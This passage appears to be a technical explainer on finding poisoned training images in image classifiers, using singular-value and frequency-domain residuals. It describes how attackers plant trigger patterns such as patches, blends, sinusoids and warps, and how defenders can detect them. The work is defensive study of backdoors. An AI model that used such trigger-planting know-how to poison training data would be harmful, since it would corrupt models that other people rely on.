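# Detecting backdoor triggers in training images with singular-value and frequency transforms

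## Poisoned training images and how a transform can expose them

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. One way to plant a backdoor in an image classifier is data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and usually relabels them as one chosen class, the target class. Someone else then trains the network on the data, and it learns to associate the trigger with the target class, so the attacker can later steer its output by adding the trigger to a new image.

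Many methods for finding poisoned images in a training set transform the images so that a few numbers describe the ordinary picture content and the trigger shows up in the remainder. The singular value decomposition (SVD) uses building blocks computed from the data, while frequency transforms such as the discrete cosine transform (DCT) use a fixed set of waves.

### A running example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 250 photographs of aeroplanes, stamps a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner of each, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The bird class now has 5,250 images. A network trained on this set still distinguishes birds from aeroplanes, but it classifies an aeroplane with a white square in the corner as a bird.

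The numbers come from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018). *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger instead of the example's square. With 250 added images, the networks assigned between 74% and 99.8% of triggered test images to the target class, depending on the trigger and the pair of classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92 to 93%, about the same as for a network trained on clean data.

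The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = t], where T adds the trigger to a test image x, f is the model and t is the target class. The rate needs a baseline because classifiers make mistakes even without poisoning. Networks that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data assigned up to 8% of the images in some triggered test sets to the target class.

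The poisoning rate is the share of images that are poisoned, measured against either the whole training set or the target class. The 250 aeroplanes make up 0.5% of the whole training set and 4.8% of the enlarged bird class. (Tran and colleagues call this 5%, because they count against the 5,000 clean birds.) The gap between the two figures grows with the number of classes. In one test in *SCR* on CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 classes, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the whole set, or 10% of the target class. The class figure matters more for a method that examines one class at a time. An attack can succeed at a very low overall rate. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face recognition system with about 50 images among some 600,000.

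Testing a model on clean images does not reveal a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors into classifiers of handwritten digits. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. In the attacks aimed at a single digit, the networks gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the triggered images.

### What the person screening the data knows

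The attacker in this setting only supplies data. Yang and colleagues describe a malicious contributor who can alter some images and, if the attack requires it, their labels, but who has no control over the model or its training. Tran and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, while Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows neither. Other backdoor attacks fall outside this threat model. Gu and colleagues consider a dishonest company that trains the model for a client, and Abbasi and colleagues cover attackers who edit a model's weights directly. In those cases the training images may contain no trace of the attack, and screening them would then miss it.

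The defender has the training images and their labels, and often a network trained on them, which is useful because it may have learned the backdoor. Sometimes the defender also has a clean reference set, a small collection of images trusted to be free of poison; Yang and colleagues use 30 per class. The defender does not know whether the training set contains poison, which class is the target, how many images the attacker altered, or what the trigger looks like. A published method may still require some of this information. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues, for example, takes as input an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess.

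Having a clean reference set is a strong assumption. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that published defences assume between 100 and 10,000 verified images, the latter being a fifth of CIFAR-10. They also cite an inspection trial in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. A defender who picks reference images by eye may therefore include poisoned ones, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one frequency-based detector perform worse than a random baseline.

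### Types of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch, such as the white square, with the same few pixels in the same place in every poisoned image. The smallest possible patch is a single altered pixel, which both Gu and colleagues and Tran and colleagues tried.

A moving patch keeps its appearance but changes position, and perhaps size, from image to image. Gu and colleagues encountered this with traffic signs, where a sticker at the foot of the sign appears wherever the sign is in the photograph. Random flips and shifts, which many people apply during training, turn a fixed patch into a moving one, so it is better to screen the stored files than the shifted copies.

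Other triggers cover the whole image. Chen and colleagues laid a faint second picture, such as a cartoon or random noise, over the original. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) used a faint sinusoid, which appears as soft vertical stripes and is identical in every row of pixels. The attack altered only images that already belonged to the target class, so every label was correct. A reviewer checking the bird class in the running example would notice 250 aeroplanes but would find nothing out of place among striped birds. In the paper's experiments, the attack needed a high poisoning rate of a fifth or more of the target class.

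*WaNet* (2021) uses a slight, smooth warp as its trigger and pastes nothing into the picture, so the change follows the edges of whatever the photograph shows. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) writes a pattern into the image's frequency coefficients, which leaves a very weak ripple over the entire image.

How much these triggers change an image depends on the measure. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared them on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The patch's largest change to any value was 0.81, and all its changes in an image added up to 13. The blended picture's largest change was only about 0.19, but its changes added up to 230. For warping, the largest change was 0.17 and the total was 47. A detector that looks for a few large changes will therefore rank these triggers differently from one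 that looks for many small changes. Tajalli and colleagues also found that some triggers with little effect on the pixels stand out clearly inside the trained network.

### Bases and energy

A grey 32×32 image is a list of 1,024 numbers, one per pixel. We can treat each pixel as a building block and its number as the amount of that block in the image. A basis is any set of 1,024 building blocks that can make up every such image in exactly one way, and the amounts are called coefficients. If every block has length one and is at right angles to all the others (the pixel-by-pixel products of any two blocks add up to zero), the change from pixels to coefficients is an orthogonal transform. This is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it preserves length, and the sum of the squared coefficients equals the sum of the squared pixel values. Engineers call this sum the energy.

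An orthogonal transform therefore preserves a trigger's total energy and changes only whether that energy is concentrated in a few coefficients or spread over many. If the white square raises each of its nine pixels by 0.5, its energy is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Spread evenly over 1,024 coefficients, that energy gives each one a size of about 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from the photograph's own coefficients. Conversely, a single frequency coefficient of size 1.5 also has an energy of 2.25, but it changes each pixel by only about 0.05 on average, which explains why the ripple of Wang and colleagues is so hard to see.

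These transforms are also linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's own, as Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. A stamped patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so the attacker in effect adds the difference between the patch and the covered pixels, which varies somewhat from image to image.

### A fixed basis and a computed one

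The DCT writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. For an image of N×N pixels with values x(n₁, n₂), the coefficients are

X(k₁, k₂) = c(k₁) c(k₂) Σ x(n₁, n₂) cos[π(2n₁+1)k₁ / 2N] cos[π(2n₂+1)k₂ / 2N]

where the sum runs over all pixels, c(0) = √(1/N), and c(k) = √(2/N) for every other k. The indices k₁ and k₂ count half-waves down and across the image. Small indices describe broad changes of brightness, and large ones fine detail. The constants matter to anyone who compares energies. Wang and colleagues print 2/√N in place of √(2/N), which makes the waves too long and breaks the conservation of energy.

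Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, so the image's energy is concentrated at low frequencies. Zeng and colleagues say the average spectrum of natural images falls off roughly with the square of the frequency. They plot the magnitude spectrum, which shows the sizes of the coefficients without their signs.

The SVD starts from a matrix A, any rectangular table of numbers, and writes it as

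A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one piece: a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers vᵀ, with a strength σ called a singular value. The columns are at right angles to one another and so are the rows, the pieces come in order of size, and the energy of A is the sum of the squared singular values. No other sum of k rank-one pieces comes closer to A, measured by energy, than the first k terms do. Subtracting those k terms leaves the singular-value residual, whose energy is the sum of the remaining σ². (The log-spectrum residual, which comes from research on visual saliency, is a different quantity: an image's log magnitude spectrum minus its own local average.)

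The two transforms differ mainly in that the DCT breaks every image into the same waves, while the SVD derives its components from the image itself. Coefficient (5, 7) of the DCT therefore has the same meaning throughout the data set, and a defender can average it, compare it between classes or train a classifier on it. Poisoned images cannot change the waves, but the waves also do not adapt to the trigger, so a 3×3 square spreads across nearly all of them. In the SVD, a uniform square is a single rank-one piece, with strength 1.5 in the example above, because it is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern. A sinusoid that repeats in every row is also rank-one, although it covers the whole image, so a trigger that the SVD can describe with one piece is not necessarily small. Whether the trigger gets its own component depends on the rest of the matrix, because the SVD can mix it with picture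 content of similar strength.

A basis adapted to the data has two drawbacks. If a defender decomposes each photograph separately, the fifth component of one does not correspond to the fifth component of the next. If the matrix holds many images, the poisoned ones help determine the basis. With enough of them, the trigger may appear among the leading components, which a defender would subtract as ordinary image content.

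### Inspecting what is left over

In each method, the defender chooses a representation in which ordinary images are compact and the trigger is not, removes the compact part and inspects the remainder. The compact part may be the low frequencies, the first few singular components, the average image of a class or, in the method of Yang and colleagues, the best approximation of an image's features by a mixture of clean reference images.

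A transform exposes a trigger when the trigger's energy falls where ordinary images have little. A sinusoid is compact in the DCT, taking up very few coefficients, fewer than most photographs, but it is still conspicuous because all its energy gathers around one horizontal frequency. A smooth trigger at low frequencies does not stand out in the DCT, whatever its shape, because ordinary images also have much of their energy there.

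The residual also contains harmless detail, such as sharp edges, lettering, texture and camera noise, so a large residual is weak evidence of poisoning by itself. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own method and look instead for a deviation that many images in a class share, since a trigger tends to shift all the images that contain it in the same direction. When they scored images by the size of the residual alone, the method missed far more of the poisoned images.

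### Whether, which and where

A defender may want to know whether a training set contains poisoned images, which images are poisoned, or what the trigger looks like and where it is in the image. Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others.

Methods for finding poisoned images rank or sort the images, and most return suspects even when none are poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method for medical images that splits each class into two clusters and suspects the smaller one. Because the clustering algorithm produces two clusters even in a clean class, the method disregards the smaller cluster if it holds more than 35% of the images. This rule prevents many false alarms, but a clean class that splits unevenly would still cause one. Yang and colleagues first check whether any class deviates far more than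 the rest, and they examine individual images only in a class that does. Without the first check, their method flagged around half of the clean images.

Two rates measure how well a detector picks out poisoned images. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector flags 240 of the 250 stamped aeroplanes and 100 of the 50,000 clean images. Its true positive rate is 96% and its false positive rate is 0.2%. If all 100 false alarms are birds, the false positive rate among the 5,000 clean birds is 2%, so the rate depends on which clean images are counted. Neither rate measures whether the detector can recover the trigger. To recover it, the defender needs a pattern in pixel coordinates, and some representations can't be converted back into one.

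### Three matrices

Papers on backdoor detection apply the SVD to three different matrices, often under similar names.

| Matrix | Size in the running example | What one component describes | Needs a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 32 × 32 for each colour | a column profile times a row profile within that image | no |
| Stacked pixels of a class | 5,250 × 3,072 | a pattern the shape of an image, and its strength in each image | no |
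| Stacked features of a class | 5,250 × 512 | a direction among the features, and its strength in each image | yes |

When working from a single image, the defender decomposes that image without comparing it with others. The residual has the same dimensions as the image, so anything that remains can be located. The method can work on a patch whose position changes from image to image as well as on a fixed one, but it cannot tell a trigger from a road sign or a bright button.

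Each image in a class becomes a row of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the rows are stacked into a matrix. Once the average image is subtracted, the SVD of this matrix is the same as principal component analysis. A square that always sits in the same corner occupies the same few columns in 250 rows, so its effect accumulates much more than that of a moving patch, which lands in different columns each time. The pixels also vary a lot between images of birds, and Tran and colleagues found the trigger's signal too weak to detect in this matrix.

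Features are the numbers that a trained network computes from an image at a chosen layer, such as the 512 numbers near the output of ResNet-18, a widely used network. For each class, both Tran and colleagues and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* subtract the average feature vector, compute the leading right singular vector v, and give image i the score sᵢ = (ãᵢ · v)², where ãᵢ is its centred feature vector. Defenders hope that the network, having learned to rely on the trigger, has made it much more prominent in the features than it was in the pixels. However, v is a list of 512 numbers with no height or width, so it can single out the stamped aeroplanes without showing that the stamp is a square or that it sits in the corner.

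## Low-rank residuals of a single image

To compute the singular-value residual of one image, which requires no clean reference set, the defender treats each colour channel as a matrix X of brightness values and subtracts the first k components of its SVD:

R = X − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

The defender can combine the three channels into one map by squaring their residuals, adding them pixel by pixel and taking the square root. Bright spots on the map are places that the first k components describe badly. To score the image, the defender can slide a small window over the map and record the highest energy at any position.

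*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a method that cleans images before classification, instead joins the three channels into one matrix. This makes little difference for a white square on a grey image. The square occupies the same rows in every channel, so it is still a single component, and its strength and the background's both grow by a factor of √3.

Engineers have used the same kind of residual to inspect flat-screen panels. *Defect inspection of patterned thin film transistor-liquid crystal display panels* (2004) describes a method that removes a panel image's dominant singular components, which capture the repeating grid of horizontal and vertical lines, and leaves pinholes, scratches and fingerprints visible. The method suits panels because their ordinary content is very nearly low-rank, more so than that of bird photographs.

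No published study appears to have measured how well this residual identifies poisoned training images. The SVD detectors in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* and *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) both work on activations inside a network. The figures below for squares, diagonals and edges come from calculations on idealised images rather than experiments.

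### Choosing the number of components

A uniform grey 32×32 image of brightness 0.5 has rank one, with a singular value of 0.5 × 32 = 16. A white 3×3 square stamped on it adds 0.5 to the brightness of the pixels it covers, which is a second rank-one piece with a singular value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The two pieces overlap, so the SVD of the stamped image mixes them slightly and gives singular values of 16.15 and 1.35. Subtracting the larger component leaves the square at 0.40 instead of 0.5, with faint dark stripes of about −0.05 along its rows and columns. About 79% of the residual's energy lies inside the square. If the defender subtracts both components, the residual is zero and the square is lost.

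Subtracting one component from a photograph leaves most of its detail in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues counted how many singular values an image needs to reach 90% of its energy. The vast majority of CIFAR-10 images needed fewer than five, and 64×64 Tiny-ImageNet images needed about ten. However, the remaining 10% is large compared with the energy of a small trigger. A 32×32 image with an average brightness of 0.5 has an energy of at least 256, so a tenth of it is about 26 or more, against 2.25 for the square. If 28 remaining components share 26 units of energy, their typical strength is about 1. The square has a strength of 1.5, so it would probably be among the larger components, and a defender who raised k enough to remove the picture's detail would remove the square too.

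Larger triggers disappear from the residual after fewer components are removed. An 8×8 square of the same contrast has strength 4, which could put it among the first few components. *Background Subtraction using Adaptive Singular Value Decomposition* (2019) reports a similar problem in traffic video, where a truck can end up in the components meant for the background.

Many methods choose k to keep a set share of the image, but they define that share differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues use the squares of the singular values. *DefensiveDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023), a defence against a different attack, uses the singular values themselves. In the stamped grey image, the first component accounts for 99.3% of the sum of the squared singular values but only 92% of the sum of the singular values. A rule to keep at least 95% would subtract one component under the first definition,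 leaving the square visible in the residual, and two under the second, erasing it.

Noise-based rules for choosing k are no better suited to the task, because they separate noise from everything else. In an n×n matrix of pure noise with standard deviation τ, the largest singular value is about 2τ√n. The Gavish–Donoho rule, a standard cutoff for removing noise, is slightly higher, at 4τ√n/√3. Cho, Ko and Kang (2026) use both as reference lines in *SRAP*, a method for protecting face photographs against face-swapping software, and warn that counting the values above them is not a test of statistical significance. For camera noise of 0.02 in a 32×32 image, the two cutoffs are 0.23 and 0.26. Subtracting every component above them would remove the white square along with the bird.

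### Strength and shape

A flat s×s patch of contrast c has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is c·s. Nine pixels of the same contrast along a diagonal have the same energy as a 3×3 square, but no two share a row or column, so they have nine singular values of c. The table gives calculated values for several patterns on an otherwise empty 32×32 image, with a contrast of 0.5 for all but the noise.

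| Pattern | Energy | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Nine pixels in a row | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Nine pixels on a diagonal | 2.25 | nine values of 0.5 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.047 | 2.25 | 32 values, the largest about 0.53 |
| L of five pixels | 1.25 | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| X of five pixels | 1.25 | 1.0 and 0.5 |

The SVD needs fewer components for shapes that line up with the rows and columns. It describes a square or a straight bar with one strong component but breaks a thin diagonal line into many weak ones. Diagonal stripes that follow a sine curve are an exception and need only two components. The singular values do not identify the shape. The L and the X, two of the shapes that Tran and colleagues used as triggers, have the same singular values in these five-pixel versions.

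Singular values also don't show how much of the image a trigger covers. One of the triggers in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) is a sine pattern with the value 0.4 sin(0.05πj) in column j. At a sixth of that amplitude, it would have a singular value of about 1.5 in a 32×32 image, the same as the white square, but would change no pixel by more than 0.07. If it remained in the residual, it would be spread over the whole map, and no small window would stand out.

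The change a stamped patch makes to an image also depends on the pixels it covers. Against a cloud of brightness 0.9, a 3×3 white square has a contrast of only 0.1 and a strength of 0.3. Over patterned feathers, the change differs from pixel to pixel, so the same square can add as many as three components instead of one.

Even a strong flat patch cannot make an image's singular values look very unusual. If the only change to the image is an added rank-one matrix, the new fifth singular value must lie between the old fourth and sixth, and the later singular values are bounded in the same way. The stamped image therefore never has more residual energy after removing k+1 components than the clean image has after removing k. This makes total residual energy a poor score, so the defender has to look at where the energy lies.

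### Singular values and position

Singular values carry no information about position. Reordering the rows of a matrix only reorders the entries of each u, and reordering the columns only reorders the entries of each v. The vectors keep their lengths and stay at right angles to one another. If A = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, then for any permutation matrices P and Q

PAQ = (PU) Σ (QᵀV)ᵀ

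and Σ has not changed. A photograph and its mirror image have exactly the same singular values. On the plain grey background, the white square gives 16.15 and 1.35 wherever it sits. So do nine separate white dots placed where any three rows cross any three columns.

This fits an older result from face recognition. Tian, Tan and colleagues (2003) found in *Do singular values contain adequate information for face recognition?* that most of the useful information about a face is in the singular vectors and little is in the singular values.

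To locate a trigger, a defender therefore has to use the singular vectors. In the grey example, the second u has entries of 0.54 in the three rows that contain the square and −0.06 in all the others. The second v has the same pattern across the columns, and the square lies where the rows and columns with large entries intersect.

### Ghost patches

The vectors can mislead when an image contains two patterns of equal strength. Suppose two identical squares sit in different rows and different columns of an otherwise empty image. Let p₁ and p₂ be their column profiles and q₁ and q₂ their row profiles, all of length one. The image is then

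1.5 p₁q₁ᵀ + 1.5 p₂q₂ᵀ

which is already a valid SVD, with one square in each component. But the following is also a valid SVD of the same image:

0.75 (p₁ + p₂)(q₁ + q₂)ᵀ + 0.75 (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)ᵀ

Multiplying out the first term gives four squares, each at half the original contrast. Two are in the right places, and the other two are ghosts that appear where the rows of one correctly placed square cross the columns of the other. The second term contains the same four squares, but its ghosts are negative, so they cancel when the defender adds the two terms.

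Because the two singular values are equal, both versions are equally valid, and software may return either one or another mixture. If the cutoff k falls between the two components, the residual may show all four squares. Nearly equal values cause similar trouble because a little noise can mix their vectors. A second pattern that isn't a trigger, such as a bright button about as strong as the white square, could also produce ghosts.

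The sum of the two components is the same in every version, so a defender can avoid ghosts by keeping components of similar strength together. Two identical squares in the same rows do not have this problem, because they form a single component of strength 2.1.

### False alarms from ordinary detail

The main subject of a photograph often remains visible after a low-rank approximation is subtracted. *Salient Region Detection and Segmentation in Images using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2016) shows an image rebuilt from different groups of singular values. The largest value alone gives the background, and the salient object emerges as smaller ones are added. In the bird class, a residual with a small k may therefore show mainly birds.

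Whether an edge causes a false alarm depends on its direction. A vertical or horizontal edge that divides a 32×32 image into two halves of different brightness is a single component, but a diagonal edge from corner to corner needs all 32 components. At a contrast of 0.5, the diagonal edge's first five singular values are 10.3, 3.5, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2, so the fourth is about as strong as the white square. After the defender subtracts all five, the remaining energy is 5.2, more than twice the square's total. Roofs and aeroplane wings could easily produce edges like this.

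Lettering is harder to rule out, since an L painted on a lorry can be identical to an L-shaped trigger. A plain white frame around a photograph has only two components, but at a contrast of 0.5 and a width of one pixel their strengths are 4.4 and 3.4. The frame shows up in the residual if k is small, and with a larger k it takes up two of the components that the defender meant for picture content.

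### Truncated SVD against adversarial patches

Researchers have tested single-image SVD more thoroughly against adversarial patches than against backdoor triggers. Adversarial patches are conspicuous stickers that an attacker designs to fool an already trained network. The network has no backdoor, and its training data may be clean. The defender keeps the large components and discards the residual, rather than searching it for a trigger, in the hope that the network then classifies the image correctly.

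In *DefensiveDR*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues truncated the SVD of each whole image, keeping 90% to 99% of the sum of the singular values. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. A 38×38 patch reduced its accuracy from 78.4% to 38.8%, and the defence raised it to 66.2%. With a 50×50 patch, the defence raised accuracy from 4.5% to 24.5%. The defence was less effective against the larger patch, although that attack was also stronger. The researchers chose how much to keep by testing on patched images and fine-tuned the network on a mixture of clean and patched images, so the SVD may not account for the whole gain.

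Later versions look for the patch first. In *ODDR*, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) cut the image into overlapping squares of 20×20 pixels and find the unusual ones with an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how quickly random splits separate an item from the rest. They then apply truncated SVD only to a window around those squares. With ResNet-152, a larger network, accuracy under attack rose from 39.3% to 79.1%, compared with 66.2% when they applied truncated SVD to the whole image. They attribute the improvement mainly to the search for outliers, so *ODDR*'s success is not evidence that the SVD can locate a patch.

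*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster version of the same approach and reports 68.65% accuracy for ResNet-50, against 66.2% for whole-image truncation. These results are not directly comparable, because accuracy without a defence was 3.0% in the *PatchBlock* experiment and 38.8% in the truncation experiment.

These results show that discarding the smaller components can disrupt a finely detailed patch. A flat white square, however, may pass through the truncation almost unchanged because it has rank one. None of the three papers tests whether the discarded residual would distinguish patched images from clean ones.

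*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) compares the SVD of an image before and after an attacker adds a faint perturbation. In its example, the singular values from about the fifth onwards changed most in relative terms, as did their vectors. A defender screening a training set can't make this comparison because they don't have the original image. Some published backdoor triggers, including the one in Chen and Xu's *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition* (2024), also appear in the smallest singular components, which contain camera noise too.

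In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) subtract a denoised copy from each image and train a second network to tell the residuals of clean images from those of attacked ones. The detector worked against attacks stronger than those in its training set. However, they remove noise with wavelets instead of the SVD, and their detector learns from labelled examples of attacked images, which someone screening a data set for an unknown trigger does not have.

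## Principal components of a class's pixels

A defender who decomposes one photograph at a time cannot tell whether the white square in its corner also appears in 249 others. Comparing all the images in the class would show this, and if the square is always in the same place, the simplest way to compare the images is to average them.

### The class mean

In the running example, one in 21 images of the enlarged bird class carries the white square. If the square raises the pixels it covers by 0.5, it raises the same pixels of the class's average image by 0.5/21, or about 0.024. That is six of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see unless the defender stretches the contrast. But the average is precise enough to reveal the shift. If a pixel's standard deviation across images is 0.25, its average over 5,250 images has a standard error of 0.25/√5,250, or about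 0.0035, which is about a seventh of the shift.

The defender can spot the square without knowing what the average would have been without the poison. The birds appear in different places against different backgrounds, so the average of thousands of photographs is a smooth blur, and a sharp square stands out against it. Neighbouring pixels also tend to rise and fall together, so the average difference between two neighbours is more precise than either average. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.95, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0011, and the step at the edge of the square is more than 20 times as large. Fewer than 60 stamped images would be enough to produce a step of five standard errors.

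A small clean reference set is a worse baseline. Yang and colleagues use 30 trusted images per class, and the average of 30 trusted bird images has a standard error of 0.046 at each pixel, nearly twice the shift.

The class mean can also show a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Stripes with an amplitude of 0.05 in a fifth of the class's images would have an amplitude of 0.01 in the mean. That is about three standard errors at a single pixel, and the same stripes recur in all 32 rows.

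A logo, date stamp or black border that appears in the same place in many photographs would leave sharp edges in the average too. The average also doesn't show which images contain the pattern. It is more useful once the defender has a group of suspect images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) clusters images by a trained network's features, then averages the images in each cluster so that a person can see what it contains. If nearly every image in a cluster has the trigger, the average shows it at almost full contrast instead of one twenty-first of it.

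### Components that can be viewed as images

The defender can look beyond the average with principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD of the class's stacked and centred pixels. Each right singular vector v has 3,072 entries, so the defender can arrange it as a 32×32 colour picture. The matching left singular vector lists how strongly each image contains that picture. The squared singular value divided by the number of images is the variance of the images along v. If the trigger had a component to itself, v would show its shape and position, and the left vector would identify the poisoned images.

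Whether it gets its own component depends on how much variance it adds. Write each image as x = z + bδ, where z is the ordinary picture, δ is the change that the trigger makes, and b is 1 in a fraction ε of the images and 0 in the rest. The variance of b is ε(1−ε). If the attacker chooses images without regard to their content, the covariance matrices add:

Cov(x) = Cov(z) + ε(1−ε) δδᵀ

The trigger therefore adds a variance of ε(1−ε)‖δ‖² in the direction of δ, and none perpendicular to it. The white square changes 27 values (nine pixels in three colours) by 0.5 each, so ‖δ‖² = 27 × 0.25 = 6.75. With ε = 1/21, the added variance is about 0.31.

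Clean photographs also vary in this direction, because some have a light corner and others a dark one. If the 27 values varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the natural variance along δ would be 0.0625. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 27 times as large, about 1.7. Neighbouring pixels mostly vary together, so the true variance is probably closer to 1.7.

The table shows the same calculation for other fixed triggers in 250 of the 5,250 images. For the flat patches, the calculation assumes that all the covered values change together.

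| Trigger | ‖δ‖² | Added variance | Natural variance in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, contrast 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.03 | up to 0.19 |
| 3×3 square, contrast 0.5 | 6.75 | 0.31 | up to 1.7 |
| 8×8 square, contrast 0.5 | 48 | 2.2 | up to 12 |
| Fixed noise over the whole image, standard deviation 0.05 | 7.7 | 0.35 | about 0.06 |

Enlarging a flat patch barely helps it stand out, because the added variance and the natural variance both grow with its area. The noise pattern has only slightly more energy than the 3×3 square, but the variance it adds is more than five times the natural variance in its direction. That natural variance is small because photographs vary mainly in broad patches of light and shade and rarely resemble a particular pattern of noise.

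In practice the poisoned images differ from the clean ones in more than the trigger. Tran and colleagues derive the same term for two groups of images, with Δ, the difference between the groups' averages, in place of δ. In the running example, Δ contains both the white square and the difference between an average aeroplane and an average bird. If the aeroplanes are lighter by 0.1 everywhere, that difference alone has an energy of about 31, more than four times the square's. The added direction would then look mostly like pale sky. The attack by Barni and colleagues would not add this difference, because the striped images would be birds with correct labels.

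### Why the leading components miss the square

With a variance of 0.0625 at each of 3,072 values, the class has a total variance of 192. Suppose the first component describes overall brightness and accounts for a quarter of that total, or 48, which is more than 150 times the variance the square adds. The square also overlaps very little with a uniform brightness pattern, so it would raise the first component's variance by only about 0.003. In a picture of that component, the square would be less than 1% brighter than its surroundings.

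None of the later components is an obvious place to look for the square. *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023) describes a common pattern in which about ten large variances are followed by a long run that falls off as a power law, then a tail of small ones. For CIFAR-10 as a whole, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that the variance of the jth component falls roughly as j^−1.35 between the 11th and the 200th. If the bird class follows the same curve and its 11th component has a variance of 3, the variance reaches 0.31 at about the 60th. Components near the 60th would have similar variances, so the SVD could split the square among several of them.

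Alternatively, the defender can subtract the leading components from every image and examine the remainder. The components with the largest variances are mostly low-frequency patterns, according to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026). The broadest waves of the DCT can approximate them. A white square in the corner of the image keeps about 65% of its energy after the defender subtracts the 16 broadest waves, but only 21% after the defender subtracts the 64 broadest. That 21% is mainly in the square's edges, because the waves reproduce its overall brightness but not its sharp edges. A square near the middle of the image would keep more than half of its energy even after the defender subtracts 64 waves.

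The residuals average zero because the defender has centred the data, so the defender has to look at their variance. Before any subtraction, the square adds about 0.011 to a natural variance of 0.0625 at each pixel it covers, an increase of 18%. Suppose the 16 broad waves remove three quarters of the natural variance. The square then adds about 0.005 to the remaining 0.016, an increase of about 31%, which makes it easier to detect. Subtracting more components does not always help further, because the poisoned images contributed to the components, and somewhere beyond the first few dozen the defender may begin to subtract the square itself.

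### Experiments with raw pixels

Tran and colleagues tested the first component by computing their spectral signature score, the squared coefficient along the top singular vector, from pixels instead of a network's features. The scores of 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones overlapped too much to separate the two groups. Turning off random flips and shifts, so that the trigger stayed in one place, did not strengthen the signal enough to separate them.

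Their theory helps explain the failure. It guarantees a separation if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With σ² = 48 and a poisoning rate of ε = 1/21, the squared distance would have to be about 6,000. Two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can't have a squared distance above 3,072, so no trigger could meet the condition at that rate. Detection may still be possible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

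The experiment is good evidence against using the top component of raw pixels to find small triggers. It doesn't rule out using the class mean, searching later components, or testing for a change confined to a few neighbouring pixels. Tran and colleagues conclude more broadly that detection needs a learned representation, but they plot only two other pixel scores, both weaker statistics. These are the norm of each image's pixel vector and that vector's correlation with a random direction.

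Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried clustering raw pixels from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their trigger inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner, and they relabelled each poisoned digit as the next one up. They reduced the images under each label to ten components using independent component analysis, a relative of PCA, and then split them into two clusters. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters correctly separated clean from poisoned for 58.6% of images, whereas treating every image as clean would have been right for 90%.

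At 33% poison, the same procedure reached 90.8% accuracy. This improvement may have little to do with the trigger, because the poisoned images in a class of zeros were nines, whose different shape could put them in a separate cluster without any trigger. The test also kept only ten components, so it could easily have discarded a weak trigger before clustering.

A trained network can provide a stronger signal while keeping the analysis in pixel space. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) applies PCA to input gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to small changes in each pixel. Coefficients along the first component clustered around zero for clean images and away from zero for poisoned ones. Comparing classes by this difference identified the target class in all 18 experiments with a blended trigger.

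### A threshold for white noise

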